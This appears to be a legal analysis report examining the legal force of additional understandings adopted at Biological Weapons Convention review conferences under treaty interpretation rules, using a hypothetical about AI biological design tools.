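# The legal force of interpretive understandings adopted at Biological Weapons Convention review conferences

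## The Convention, its review conferences and the rules of treaty interpretation

The parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. About every five years they hold a conference to review how the treaty is working. Most of these conferences have ended with a final declaration containing "additional understandings", statements in which the parties interpret a provision of the Convention or set out how states should implement it. For instance, Article I does not expressly forbid the use of biological weapons, but the 1996 conference reaffirmed that use violates the Convention, according to a treaty summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

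Suppose the next review conference adopts a similar sentence declaring that AI design tools fall under the Convention. An AI design tool here means software that uses machine learning to propose or alter biological sequences or molecules, or a general AI model that can do or direct such work. Suppose also that a company in one of the states parties offers such a tool for anyone to download, and that the state's government has no law on the matter and does not want one. Would that government now be in breach of an international obligation, or would it only have disappointed the other delegations?

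The Convention does not directly settle what legal force the additional understandings adopted at review conferences have. It provides for a conference to review how the treaty operates, but no article gives that conference the power to make new law or issue binding interpretations. Any legal force an additional understanding has must therefore come from the general law of treaty interpretation.

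### The Convention in outline

The Convention has 15 articles, and Article I contains the central ban. It covers biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins in armed conflict or for other hostile purposes.

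Lawyers call the test of peaceful justification the general purpose criterion. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes it as an intent-based definition. For example, doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, and a hospital may lawfully stock it for that purpose. A state that held kilograms of the same toxin, with no patients or research to account for it, would violate Article I. Because the drafters wrote a test rather than a list of banned agents, the ban covers pathogens that nobody had thought of in 1972, including any designed with the help of a computer program. It is less clear whether the ban covers the program itself, since Article I names agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery,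 and a program is not obviously any of these.

Under Article III, a party may not transfer the forbidden items to any recipient, or in any way assist, encourage or induce a state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Article IV requires each party to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, explains that each party is largely free to choose how it does this. If the government in the example has a duty to regulate its software company, that duty most likely comes from Article IV.

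Under Article V, the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems relating to the Convention's objective or application. Under Article VI, a party that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens.

Under Article X, the parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology, and to apply the Convention in a way that does not hamper economic or technological development. Any reading of the treaty that restricted tools with medical uses would have to be consistent with both commitments. Article XI sets out the amendment procedure, under which a change binds only the states that accept it. Article XII provides for the review conference and requires it to take account of new scientific and technological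 developments relevant to the Convention. Revill and colleagues judge, however, that no conference has carried out a systematic, in-depth review of the science.

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC has no international organisation to implement it, and it has no inspectorate or court of its own. The parties fund a small secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, which the 2022 review conference enlarged from three staff to four (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The unit supports meetings and collects the parties' annual reports, but it does not rule on what the treaty means. The Convention does not send disputes to the International Court of Justice either. The Security Council may investigate, but each of its five permanent members, all of them parties to the Convention, can veto a resolution. In practice, the parties themselves interpret the treaty. Lawyers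 call an interpretation that the parties agree on together an "authentic interpretation", as opposed to one by a court, an expert body or a scholar.

The Convention has 189 parties, according to UNODA's figure for 2026. Four further states (Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria) have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Some sources give 190, including *Biological weapons and health security threats* from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. NTI gives one number in its status box and the other in its text. The order of accessions supports the lower figure. Micronesia became the 187th party in July 2024 and Comoros the 188th in February 2025, and Kiribati followed that May.

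### How a review conference works

Read literally, Article XII calls for one conference, five years after the Convention entered into force in 1975. The parties held it in March 1980 and then kept meeting. In 2011 they decided to hold a conference at least every five years. The ninth and latest took place in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, a year later than planned because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

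Government delegations make the decisions at review conferences. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists 137 of them, so roughly a quarter of the parties did not attend. Egypt and Syria attended as signatories, able to speak but not to take part in decisions. Comoros, Djibouti, Israel and South Sudan, then neither parties nor signatories, attended as observers, alongside UN bodies, agencies such as the World Health Organization and Interpol, and 48 non-governmental organisations and research institutes.

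Work on the final document starts well before the conference opens, when a Preparatory Committee of the parties settles the agenda and asks the Implementation Support Unit for background papers, including a compilation of the additional understandings from earlier conferences. Delegations submit their own proposals as working papers. At the conference, after a general debate, a Committee of the Whole, open to every delegation, goes through the Convention article by article and tries to agree on language for each. In 2011, that committee's report to the plenary, the formal meeting of the full conference, included the draft final document (UN Geneva, *Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference Notes Report*, 2011). The conference president holds informal consultations on difficult subjects, often helped by diplomats who each take charge of one topic. The plenary then adopts the final document.

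The rules of procedure allow a vote on matters of substance only as a last resort. Under rule 28, delegates must first exhaust all efforts to reach consensus, and the president then defers the vote for 48 hours so that they can try again. If they fail, a text needs two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the states taking part in the conference. This account of the rule comes from *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, a copy from an earlier conference on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Revill and colleagues report that the rules have changed little over the years, and they found that the parties had never resorted to a vote. The parties have adopted everything of substance by consensus, meaning without a vote or formal objection. A delegation that dislikes a sentence but keeps silent does not prevent consensus, so adoption need not mean that everyone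 agrees with the content.

Secrecy makes it even harder to tell what a silent delegation thought. Under the same rules, the plenary normally meets in public and the secretariat keeps summary records of it, but the committees, where delegates argue over the wording, meet in private. There may therefore be little evidence, apart from the text itself, of whether a state understood a sentence as law or as encouragement.

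Consensus also gives every delegation a veto, which delegations have used. At the 2022 review conference, the Committee of the Whole held 11 meetings and ended with a compilation of proposals on which it could not agree. On the last day the president announced that he had dropped the article-by-article review for lack of consensus, according to CBW Events' daily report *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). The parties adopted the remaining text. The Fifth Review Conference, which the parties suspended in 2001 and resumed in 2002, had also failed to agree on an article-by-article review. The most recent additional understandings therefore date from the Eighth Review Conference, in 2016.

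The official definition of an additional understanding, which Revill and colleagues quote from the Implementation Support Unit's compilation, covers two kinds of statement. The first interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope of a provision, and would include a sentence declaring that the word "equipment" covers certain software. The second gives instructions, guidelines or recommendations on how states should implement a provision, and would include a sentence encouraging them to screen the users of such software. It is much less clear that such a recommendation alters what the treaty means.

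### Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the Vienna Convention) contains the rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 sets out the general rule, and Article 32 covers supplementary means of interpretation.

Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "equipment" in Article I of the BWC suggests physical apparatus, though people also speak of computer equipment. Its immediate context is the phrase "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins". The object and purpose appear in the preamble, where the parties declare themselves determined to exclude completely the possibility that anyone will use biological agents as weapons. A lawyer arguing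 for a narrow reading would rely on the neighbouring words, and one arguing for a broad reading would rely on the preamble.

"Context" is a technical term here. Under Article 31(2) it comprises the whole text, with its preamble and annexes, together with agreements and instruments that the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. A declaration by a review conference decades later cannot be context in this sense. It can only enter through Article 31(3), which lists what "shall be taken into account, together with the context":

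- (a) any "subsequent agreement" in which the parties settle how to interpret the treaty or apply its provisions;
- (b) any "subsequent practice" in applying the treaty that shows the parties agree on what it means;
- (c) any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties.

The word "shall" means that an interpreter who finds a subsequent agreement must take it into account, even if the ordinary meaning of the text seems clear without it. But taking an agreement into account does not necessarily mean following it, and the phrase leaves open how much weight the agreement carries against the other elements. Article 31(4) adds that a term has a special meaning if the parties intended it to.

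Article 32 permits but does not require an interpreter to use supplementary means, such as the negotiating records and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. These may confirm the meaning reached under Article 31. They may determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Conduct by the parties that does not establish their agreement can still serve as a supplementary means. Every interpreter of the BWC must therefore consider an additional understanding if it is a subsequent agreement, but may choose whether to consider one that is merely a supplementary means, and would use it mostly to support a conclusion already reached.

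One objection to using these rules is that the Vienna Convention does not itself apply to the BWC. Under Article 4, it applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, when the BWC had been in force for almost five years. The First Review Conference opened a few weeks later, in March 1980, but Article 4 depends on the date of the treaty rather than the date of the understanding. Several important parties to the BWC, including France, India and the United States, have also never joined the Vienna Convention.

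Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also exist as customary international law. Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, whether or not they have joined a treaty that contains them. The International Court of Justice has treated the two articles as custom for decades. In 1999 it interpreted an Anglo-German treaty of 1890 to decide a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe river. Neither state was a party to the Vienna Convention, but both accepted that Article 31 reflected custom, and the Court applied it to a treaty almost eighty years older than the article.

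The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law, took the same view in its 2018 conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice (the ILC Conclusions). Conclusion 2 affirms that the rules in Articles 31 and 32 apply as customary law. It also describes interpretation as a single combined operation, so the order of the paragraphs in Article 31 is not a ranking. The ILC Conclusions are not a treaty and are not binding by themselves. The International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to interpretation of treaties*, a guide to the project's history, records that the General Assembly took note of them in resolution 73/202 and brought them to the attention of states and of all who interpret treaties. But the customary status of Articles 31 and 32 was already settled law,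 so a state would have very little basis for arguing that those rules do not apply to the BWC.

The Tenth Review Conference must take place no later than 2027. The Working Group that the parties set up in 2022 to find ways of strengthening the Convention will submit its recommendations to that conference or to an earlier special conference. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group in a video address on 7 December 2026 that AI risked dramatically increasing the biological threat. Any additional understanding adopted in 2027 would be the parties' first in eleven years.

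## What the additional understandings say

The phrase "additional understandings and agreements" comes from the title of the compilation that the Implementation Support Unit prepares for review conferences, and does not appear in the Convention. Under the definition in the 2016 edition, which Revill and colleagues quote, an additional understanding either (a) "interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope" of a provision, or (b) provides "instructions, guidelines or recommendations" on implementing it.

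This definition helps officials sort a large amount of text, but it does not determine legal force. VERTIC's *Background documents*, a reading list from a London non-profit that works on treaty verification, describes the Unit's overview of the understandings as a guide only and refers readers to the final documents for the authoritative wording. The compilations are useful mainly for tracing a statement back through earlier conferences. A correction to the United Nations' *Background information document showing the additional understandings and agreements reached by previous review conferences* (2006) gives one such trail as "IV.I.5, III.I.3, II.I.5", where each entry lists the conference, the article and the paragraph. In the 1996 and 1991 declarations, from the fourth and third conferences, those paragraphs state that the Convention "unequivocally covers" all biological agents and toxins,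 whether natural or artificial. The trail therefore dates that statement to the second conference, in 1986.

The latest compilation on UNODA's list is dated 10 January 2022. The review conference at the end of that year adopted no final declaration, so the compilation is still up to date.

### Interpretation and instruction

The two parts of the definition may differ in legal weight. A statement under part (a) concerns what the treaty already requires. In 1996, for example, the parties affirmed that Article I covers biological agents and toxins "as well as their components". If that is the agreed meaning of Article I, a government that stockpiles the separate parts of a toxin for hostile use violates the Convention, whether or not the 1996 declaration is itself binding.

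A statement under part (b) proposes a way to meet an existing obligation. For example, in 2006 the parties encouraged each state to name a national contact point for the Convention. A state that has good laws and enforces them may meet all the requirements of Article IV without naming a contact point.

Part (b) can matter legally as well as part (a). Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention covers agreements on the application of a treaty as well as on its interpretation, so an instruction is not excluded merely because it concerns implementation. The usual obstacle is that the parties have not agreed that anyone must follow it. Some sentences also belong to both parts. When the parties called in 2006 for "effective national export controls" to implement Article III, they were recommending a method, but the recommendation makes little sense unless they also read Article III as requiring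 governments to restrain private exporters in some way.

### The record from 1980 to 2016

In the modest declaration of the First Review Conference, in March 1980, the parties expressed the belief that Article I had proved comprehensive enough to cover recent scientific developments. They also recognised under Article V that any party could request a consultative meeting of experts. A suspicious anthrax outbreak had occurred in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk the year before, but Revill and colleagues report that delegations set the matter aside until they had agreed the declaration. In 1996 the parties similarly left out Iraq's admission that it had violated the Convention. Keeping current accusations out of the text has helped to preserve consensus, but it also means that the understandings are mostly general statements that rarely show how the parties would apply an article to a particular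 state's conduct.

In 1986 the parties added the statement on natural and artificial agents. Under Article V they agreed on a procedure for calling consultative meetings and on confidence-building measures, which are annual exchanges of information on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. Experts worked out the details of the exchanges the following year.

The 1991 conference went much further, and the United Nations' *Final Document of the Third Review Conference* (1992) contains early versions of many later understandings. Under Article I, the parties affirmed that the ban extends to agents harmful to animals and plants, and they added the statement on open-air release discussed below. Under Article III, they affirmed that the article is comprehensive enough to cover "any recipient whatsoever", including subnational ones. This is of limited help because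 the article already banned transfers to any recipient. The article's ban on assistance does not mention private groups, and because the understanding refers to recipients, it leaves open whether Article III forbids a government to help a terrorist group without transferring any of the listed items.

Under Article IV, the 1991 conference cited criminal legislation as an example of the measures some states had taken, and invited parties to consider applying their measures to their nationals abroad. Under Article V, it extended the annual exchange to cover national legislation, vaccine factories and past offensive programmes.

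Article VII commits parties to assist any party that the Security Council finds has been endangered by a violation of the Convention. The 1991 conference considered that states could provide emergency help while the Council was still deliberating, and that the United Nations could coordinate it. Under Article X, the parties urged countries with advanced biotechnology to share it, especially with developing countries. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to collate annual reports on how states were implementing the article.

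In 1996 the parties reaffirmed that using biological weapons violates Article I, and they added genome studies to a list of sciences the article covers. Under Article III, they noted that states should consider ways to stop individuals and subnational groups from acquiring agents through transfers. They also discussed common guidelines for transfers but did not agree on any. Guthrie (2007), in *A New Lease of Life*, a study for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, points out that states were then negotiating a protocol to strengthen the Convention. Several parts of the 1996 text therefore refer to those negotiations.

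Guthrie's comparison of the 1996 and 2006 declarations shows how much the section on Article IV grew. In 2006 the parties called upon every state to adopt "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures, including penal legislation", so criminal law, previously just an example, had become central to what they expected. The declaration also covered laboratory security, disease surveillance, codes of conduct and the education of scientists. Under Article I, it replaced the list of sciences with a general reference to the life sciences and other relevant fields, because some delegations feared that any list would leave something out. The mention of export controls under Article III was also new. Guthrie attributes it to states that had traditionally opposed such controls but were beginning to see that they too were vulnerable if terrorists acquired prohibited items.

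Under Article VII, the 2006 conference took note of parties' willingness to help a state attacked by someone other than a party to the Convention, a case the article does not clearly cover. Under Article X, it urged states to review their national rules on transfers for consistency with the whole Convention.

The United Nations' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) repeats the 2006 text on Article I almost word for word. Most of the changes in 2011 were procedural, including revised forms for the annual exchange and a standing item on science for the meetings of 2012 to 2015. The 2016 declaration kept most of the earlier language on Article I. Revill and colleagues found that a recent Ebola outbreak had led delegations to focus more on assistance under Article VII.

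### Sorting the understandings by wording and function

These declarations use a small set of verbs, ranging from "agrees" to "encourages". The table sorts some typical statements by what they do rather than by how strong their verbs seem.

| Function | Typical verb | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define what a provision covers | declares, reaffirms that | Agents and toxins, "as well as their components", fall under Article I (2006) |
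| Name forbidden conduct | notes that | Certain open-air experiments are "inconsistent with the undertakings contained in Article I" (1991) |
| Set a procedure | agrees that | States send in their data "no later than 15 April on an annual basis" (1991) |
| Limit how states may use a provision | reiterates that | States "should not use the provisions of this Article to impose restrictions" on peaceful transfers (2006) |
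| Exhort | urges, encourages, calls upon | The conference "encourages States Parties to designate a national focal point" (2006) |
| Record a fact or a wish | notes, takes note of | The conference "takes note of desires expressed" for a prompt response to requests for help (1991) |

The verb that introduces an understanding does not reliably indicate what kind of statement follows. In 1991 the parties used "notes" both for the fact that nobody had ever invoked Article VI and for the legal conclusion that some experiments are inconsistent with Article I. "Agrees" introduces the 60-day limit for convening a formal consultative meeting, but also the opinion that a "positive approach" to questions of compliance is in everyone's interest, which no state could breach.

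The words after the verb are usually more informative. A state that agrees that specified conduct is inconsistent with an article has little room to continue that conduct, but it has much more room if it agrees only that states "should" or "could" do something. Even an agreed definition can be a guideline. In 1991 the parties agreed to define an outbreak as an unusually large or unexpected number of cases of an illness in a given place at a given time, but then recommended that states "take guidance" from the definition when deciding what to report.

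The parties have also used plainly legal terms. In the 2006 text on Article X, reprinted in the United Nations' *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), they recalled that they "have a legal obligation to facilitate" the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. This wording gives some support to the argument that milder words elsewhere in the same declaration must mean something milder. The support is limited because Article X itself says that the parties "undertake to facilitate" that exchange, so the sentence repeats an existing treaty obligation. It does not show that the parties would use "legal obligation" whenever they meant to settle the meaning of a disputed term.

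### Open-air release of pathogens

The understanding on open-air release is the clearest example of an understanding that names forbidden conduct. It appears in the 1991 declaration, apparently for the first time. The parties noted that experiments involving the "open-air release of pathogens or toxins" harmful to people, animals or plants are inconsistent with Article I if the experiments have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. They repeated the statement, with small changes, in 1996, 2006, 2011 and 2016.

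Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, but it does not mention experiments or releases. Suppose that a government lawfully holds a small quantity of a pathogen for vaccine research, and its army sprays some of it over an empty range to see how far the cloud drifts. The army has not produced or stockpiled anything, and its lawyers might add that it has not developed a weapon either, since it was only doing weather research. Designers of a biological weapon need this kind of information, however, because an agent that dies in sunlight or sinks to the ground is of little military use. The understanding rules out the lawyers' argument by treating such a test as contrary to undertakings the government has already given.

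The understanding does not ban outdoor work in general. A farmer who sprays a crop with bacteria that kill caterpillars is releasing something harmful to animals, but for a peaceful purpose. An army that tests its detectors with a harmless bacterium is not releasing a harmful pathogen. The case is harder when an army tests its detectors outdoors with a dangerous agent and claims a protective purpose. The understanding provides no threshold of quantity or danger for such a test and no procedure for checking the claim.

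Other parts of the 1991 document support this limited reading. States use one of the forms annexed to the declaration to describe the work of their biological defence facilities, including any "outdoor studies of biological aerosols". The parties would hardly have asked one another to declare such studies every year if they had thought them all illegal.

A change in the wording could also matter. In 1991 the parties wrote of experimentation "that has no justification", so the experiment needed a peaceful purpose. From 1996 the text reads "that have no justification", and the plural verb fits the pathogens or toxins better than the experiment. On a strict reading, the later version condemns only the release of agents that a state had no right to hold, which adds almost nothing to Article I. It would not cover the army in the example, which held its pathogen lawfully.

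Nothing in Guthrie's account of the 1996 and 2006 texts suggests that anyone intended this, and a drafting slip is a much more likely explanation. The 2006 conference also changed "animals or plants" to "animals and plants", and nobody thinks an agent must now harm people, animals and plants together. Delegates who draft by consensus at the end of a three-week conference do not weigh each word as treaty drafters would, so an argument that depends on one word in a declaration is weak.

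### The Fifth and Ninth Review Conferences

Two of the nine conferences adopted no understandings on the articles. The Fifth met in November 2001, a few months after the United States had announced that it would not accept any product of the Ad Hoc Group, the body negotiating the protocol. Delegations could not agree what should happen to the group. On the last morning, 7 December, the chair of the drafting committee released a still incomplete text. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Draft Final Declaration* (2001) reproduces it with the contested language in bold. The parties then suspended the conference for almost a year.

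When the states parties met again, they did not return to the draft. On 14 November 2002 they decided by consensus to hold three annual meetings before the next review conference, according to the conference's final document (United Nations, 2002). The meetings were to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on a few topics, including national legislation, disease surveillance and codes of conduct. Much of the new material under Article IV in 2006 came out of these meetings.

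The uncontested parts of the 2001 draft are some evidence of what delegations were prepared to accept, but they are not an agreement that a state can rely on. A delegation may not object to a sentence because it expects to gain something elsewhere in the text, and in 2001 delegations never completed that exchange.

The outcome in 2022 was similar. Delegations could not agree on a draft final declaration, so the document they adopted covers only the organisation of the conference and its decisions and recommendations. It leaves out the article-by-article review, including points that earlier conferences had repeated for decades.

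The Ninth BWC Review Conference's decisions were almost entirely about future work. It gave the Working Group seven subjects, including compliance and verification, national implementation, and scientific developments, and allowed the group to consider "possible legally-binding measures". It also decided to develop two mechanisms, one for cooperation under Article X and one for reviewing science, though only "with a view to establishing" them once the group had made recommendations. These decisions matter politically, but none interprets Article I, III or IV. The nearest thing to an understanding is a paragraph reaffirming the 2011 decision on how often to hold review conferences.

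### Whether an understanding lapses if a later conference does not repeat it

Neither the Convention nor the general law of treaties contains a rule that understandings expire at the next review conference. Under such a rule, the 2016 understandings would have expired in December 2022 and none would remain. Once the parties have agreed what a provision means, their silence at the next conference does not amount to agreement on a different meaning.

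The parties' own conduct supports the same conclusion. In 2006, after a decade without a final declaration, they reaffirmed that the consultation procedures of 1986 and 1991 "remain valid". The word "remain" implies that the procedures had been valid throughout that decade, and the parties did not readopt them. In 2022 the parties told the Working Group to take into account, as appropriate, all documents they had agreed under the Convention. They also noted that creating the group did not supersede the mandate a special conference gave the Ad Hoc Group in 1994, although the Ad Hoc Group had not negotiated since 2001. CBW Events reported that in 2024 the Unit gave the Working Group a background paper that included the relevant decisions of past review conferences on Article VII.

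The main opposing argument is that delegations would have little reason to reaffirm the same sentences every five years if an understanding stood until someone revoked it. Nicholas Sims, a historian of the Convention whom Revill and colleagues quote, explains the repetition by describing the conferences as a "cumulative process" in which the parties reaffirm earlier understandings and, where they can, build on them. Another explanation is how the declarations are drafted. In 2011 the chair of the Committee of the Whole circulated the 2006 declaration with the paragraphs that delegations wanted to change marked in bold, so old sentences survived unless somebody objected.

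Repeating an understanding also involves states that were absent the first time. Only 78 parties took part in the 1991 conference, and the Convention now has 189. A state that joined in 2005 had no part in the 1991 statement on open-air release, but it could have objected when the text came up again in 2006, 2011 or 2016. The few states that have joined since 2016 have not had that opportunity.

An understanding's omission from a new declaration is stronger evidence that the parties abandoned it than the absence of any declaration, but the reason for the omission matters. In 2006 the parties called under Article III for measures to protect and safeguard dangerous agents, and the 2011 declaration left that paragraph out of its section on the article. The 2006 text on Article IV already contained a similar call, so the drafters may only have been removing a duplicate. Also in 2006, a broader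 formula replaced the list of sciences, and nobody could sensibly argue that Article I therefore stopped covering genetic engineering. To show that the parties had abandoned an understanding, a state would need further evidence, such as a contradictory text or a record of delegations rejecting it.

Exhortations may lose force sooner. In 1996 the parties appealed to their scientific communities to support only work with a peaceful justification, but they left this appeal out of the 2006 text on Article I. An appeal depends on governments repeating it, so one that no government has mentioned for twenty years has little practical effect, whether or not it has formally lapsed.

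## When a conference decision is a subsequent agreement

The additional understandings stay in place until the parties change them, but this does not settle their legal status. At most, a lawyer can claim that an understanding is a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention. If so, anyone interpreting the BWC must take it into account.

That claim rests on four premises, and a conference decision has to meet all of them:

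1. The parties performed a common act after concluding the treaty.
2. All the parties agreed.
3. They took a position on what the treaty means or how it applies.
4. They agreed on the substance of that position as well as on the words.

### Common acts and positions on interpretation

An agreement is made by a common act, while practice builds up from the conduct of many states acting separately. *Second report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (Nolte, 2014) states that a conference decision must embody the agreement in a "single common act". Georg Nolte was the Special Rapporteur for the ILC Conclusions, so he prepared the drafts that the Commission debated. A final declaration meets the requirement of a common act because the plenary adopts it as one document. The draft declaration of 2001 and the compilation of proposals from 2022 do not, because the parties never adopted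 them.

A subsequent agreement needs no particular form. In 2011 the parties to the treaty on dumping waste at sea asked the International Maritime Organization's legal office about an interpretive resolution they were considering. The lawyers replied that a subsequent agreement could be a resolution, or even a decision noted in a meeting's summary records, provided the intention was clear.

It is harder to tell whether the parties have taken a position on interpretation. The International Law Commission made this the central question in identifying a subsequent agreement in the text it provisionally adopted in 2014. Parties that only set up a practical arrangement have normally taken no such position. Nolte's example is a 2011 memorandum between the United States and Mexico on cross-border trucking. The two governments did not mention Canada, the third party to the North American Free Trade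 Agreement, and they declared the memorandum to be "without prejudice" to their rights under that agreement. Nolte concluded that they had made a working arrangement without taking a position on what the treaty meant. The BWC's 15 April deadline for submitting annual data looks similar, since it settles nothing about the meaning of Article V.

Article 31(3)(a) also mentions agreements on the "application" of a treaty. Pakistan proposed this wording at the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention, and nobody there explained its purpose. In Nolte's view, an agreement on application is just one example of an agreement on interpretation, because a state cannot apply a rule without first deciding what it means. He also cautions that a state that applies a treaty in one way does not necessarily think that every other way is unlawful. For example, a government that carries out Article IV of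 the BWC by licensing its laboratories takes the position that licensing is a suitable measure, but it does not accuse governments without a licensing system of violating the BWC.

### Conclusion 11 and its use of the BWC

Conclusion 11(1) of the ILC's 2018 Conclusions defines a Conference of States Parties as a meeting of the parties to review or implement a treaty. The Commission excluded meetings at which states act as members of an organ of an international organisation, so the conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention falls outside the definition. The BWC has no organisation, so its review conferences fall within it, and the Commission lists them first among its examples. The definition is also broad enough to include a special conference or an annual meeting of the parties.

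Under the second paragraph, the legal effect of a decision "depends primarily on the treaty and any applicable rules of procedure". The BWC does not settle what that effect is, and its conferences' rules of procedure govern only how delegates adopt a text. The Commission says that if a treaty gives its conference no power to take binding decisions, it does not follow that the conference's decisions are legally irrelevant or only political commitments.

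Under the test in the third paragraph, a decision embodies a subsequent agreement insofar as it "expresses agreement in substance between the parties", whatever form or procedure they used.

The Commission states that conference decisions may constitute or reflect subsequent agreements, and its first example is the additional understandings that the BWC's review conference "has regularly adopted". It quotes the Implementation Support Unit's two-part definition of these understandings and treats both kinds of statement as ways of interpreting the Convention. A few paragraphs later it cites a specific one, the 1991 statement that Article I covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans.

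No other authority of comparable standing deals so directly with the BWC, and a government that wanted to rely on an understanding would surely start with this passage. But it is brief. The Commission accepted the Unit's whole definition, including the part about recommendations, without examining who had attended the conferences, whether anyone had dissented or how states had behaved afterwards. It also did not classify every understanding as a subsequent agreement.

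In 2014, Nolte wrote only that the understandings "may constitute" subsequent agreements. The 2018 commentary uses "may" in its general sentence about conference decisions, but does not qualify its sentences about the BWC in this way. It would be rash to infer much from this change, because the Commission also warned that an interpreter must always identify the character of a decision carefully, and that parties often intend a decision to have no particular legal significance.

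A second difference, which could matter more in a dispute, is that Nolte favoured a presumption against treating conference decisions in general as subsequent agreements, while the Commission's final commentary contains no presumption either way, so the answer depends on the circumstances of each case. Nolte's reason was that he thought many conference decisions were never meant as interpretations. His presumption would no longer apply once the parties had made it sufficiently clear that they were agreeing on an interpretation. He criticised the legal counsel of the World Health Organization for going too far the other way by saying that decisions under the tobacco control convention "undoubtedly" are subsequent agreements.

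Under a presumption against subsequent agreement, a government that denied the force of an understanding could wait for its opponent to prove a clear intention. Without the presumption, both sides would have to argue from the evidence. The Commission would have them consider how specific and clear the terms are, the decision as a whole and its purpose, and how states have applied it. A precise statement about the scope of Article I should qualify as a subsequent agreement under either approach, and a vague appeal should not. The choice of approach affects the many sentences in BWC declarations that fall between the two.

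Parties to other treaties have sometimes made it easy to classify a decision as a subsequent agreement. In 2011 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste disagreed about how many of them had to accept an amendment before it took effect. They decided that the relevant paragraph "should be interpreted to mean" three quarters of those who were parties when the conference adopted the amendment. That wording is clearly an interpretation rather than a recommendation, but BWC declarations are seldom so explicit.

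### Governments' criticisms of the draft

Nolte's *Fifth report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) records that governments broadly supported the draft of Conclusion 11. Greece questioned whether conferences needed a separate conclusion but did not object to the content. El Salvador found the conclusion very useful.

The United States made the most substantial criticism, fearing that readers would think subsequent agreements were a normal product of treaty conferences when they were "by far the exception". It wanted the text to include a statement that such an outcome was neither widespread nor easy to demonstrate. Nolte replied that the Commission had already met the concern by adding a sentence to the second paragraph saying that conference decisions often provide a range of practical options for implementing a treaty. He also thought that legal conclusions should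 not normally include predictions of how often they will apply. Ireland wanted to move the added sentence to the commentary, and the Czech Republic wanted to delete it.

The American criticism is about how often conference decisions meet the test, so it does not show that any particular BWC understanding fails it. Nolte's summary of the comments on this conclusion mentions no government objecting to the BWC as an example. That is weak evidence of approval, since governments do not comment on every line of a commentary.

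France raised a deeper problem with a neighbouring conclusion, under which an agreement on interpretation need not be legally binding. France argued that purely political acts might then count as such agreements. Nolte answered that the conclusion requires a common understanding of the treaty's meaning which the parties "are aware of and accept", and that such an understanding cannot be purely political. He is right as a matter of definition, but diplomats often describe BWC understandings as politically binding, meaning that states expect one another to keep them although a breach is not in itself a breach of law. When a delegation accepted a sentence on that basis, someone still has to establish whether it was accepting an interpretation or making a political promise, and Nolte's answer gives no method for doing so.

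South Africa asked whether the same principles would apply to large groups of states meeting in other forums. Nolte thought the meeting had to be a meeting of the parties to the treaty in question. A group of exporting countries, or a summit on some new technology, therefore cannot adopt a subsequent agreement under the BWC merely because many of the governments present are parties. The United States insisted that a conference is only a means of reaching agreement, and that an interpreter must find agreement among all the parties. Nolte thought the text already made this clear.

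### Consensus and agreement in substance

No BWC conference has voted on a matter of substance, so the claim that all the parties agreed rests on consensus. The Commission quotes rule 28 from the 1980 conference as an early example of a formula that is now standard at treaty conferences.

The UN's Office of Legal Affairs warns that a decision by consensus may not reflect unanimity of opinion on the substance. The Commission's commentary therefore states that adoption by consensus is not a sufficient condition for an agreement under Article 31(3). In 2014 Nolte had called consensus "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition". The Commission dropped "necessary", which fits its view that procedure does not matter, since a unanimous vote in which every party took part could also embody a subsequent agreement.

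Conclusion 11 ends with the words "including adoption by consensus", which have caused some confusion. Nolte's first draft did not mention consensus. The Commission added the reference to dispel the idea that consensus always amounts to agreement in substance, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that consensus is enough. The United Kingdom warned of misinterpretation and, like Ireland, suggested moving the reference to the commentary. Nolte thought the concern was mainly about style and wanted to keep the reference in the text because he considered consensus the most important category in practice. Japan, Malaysia and Iran, all parties to the BWC, stressed during the same debates that a decision by consensus does not necessarily mean agreement in substance. They could therefore hardly accept an argument that consensus on a BWC declaration is enough to establish such agreement.

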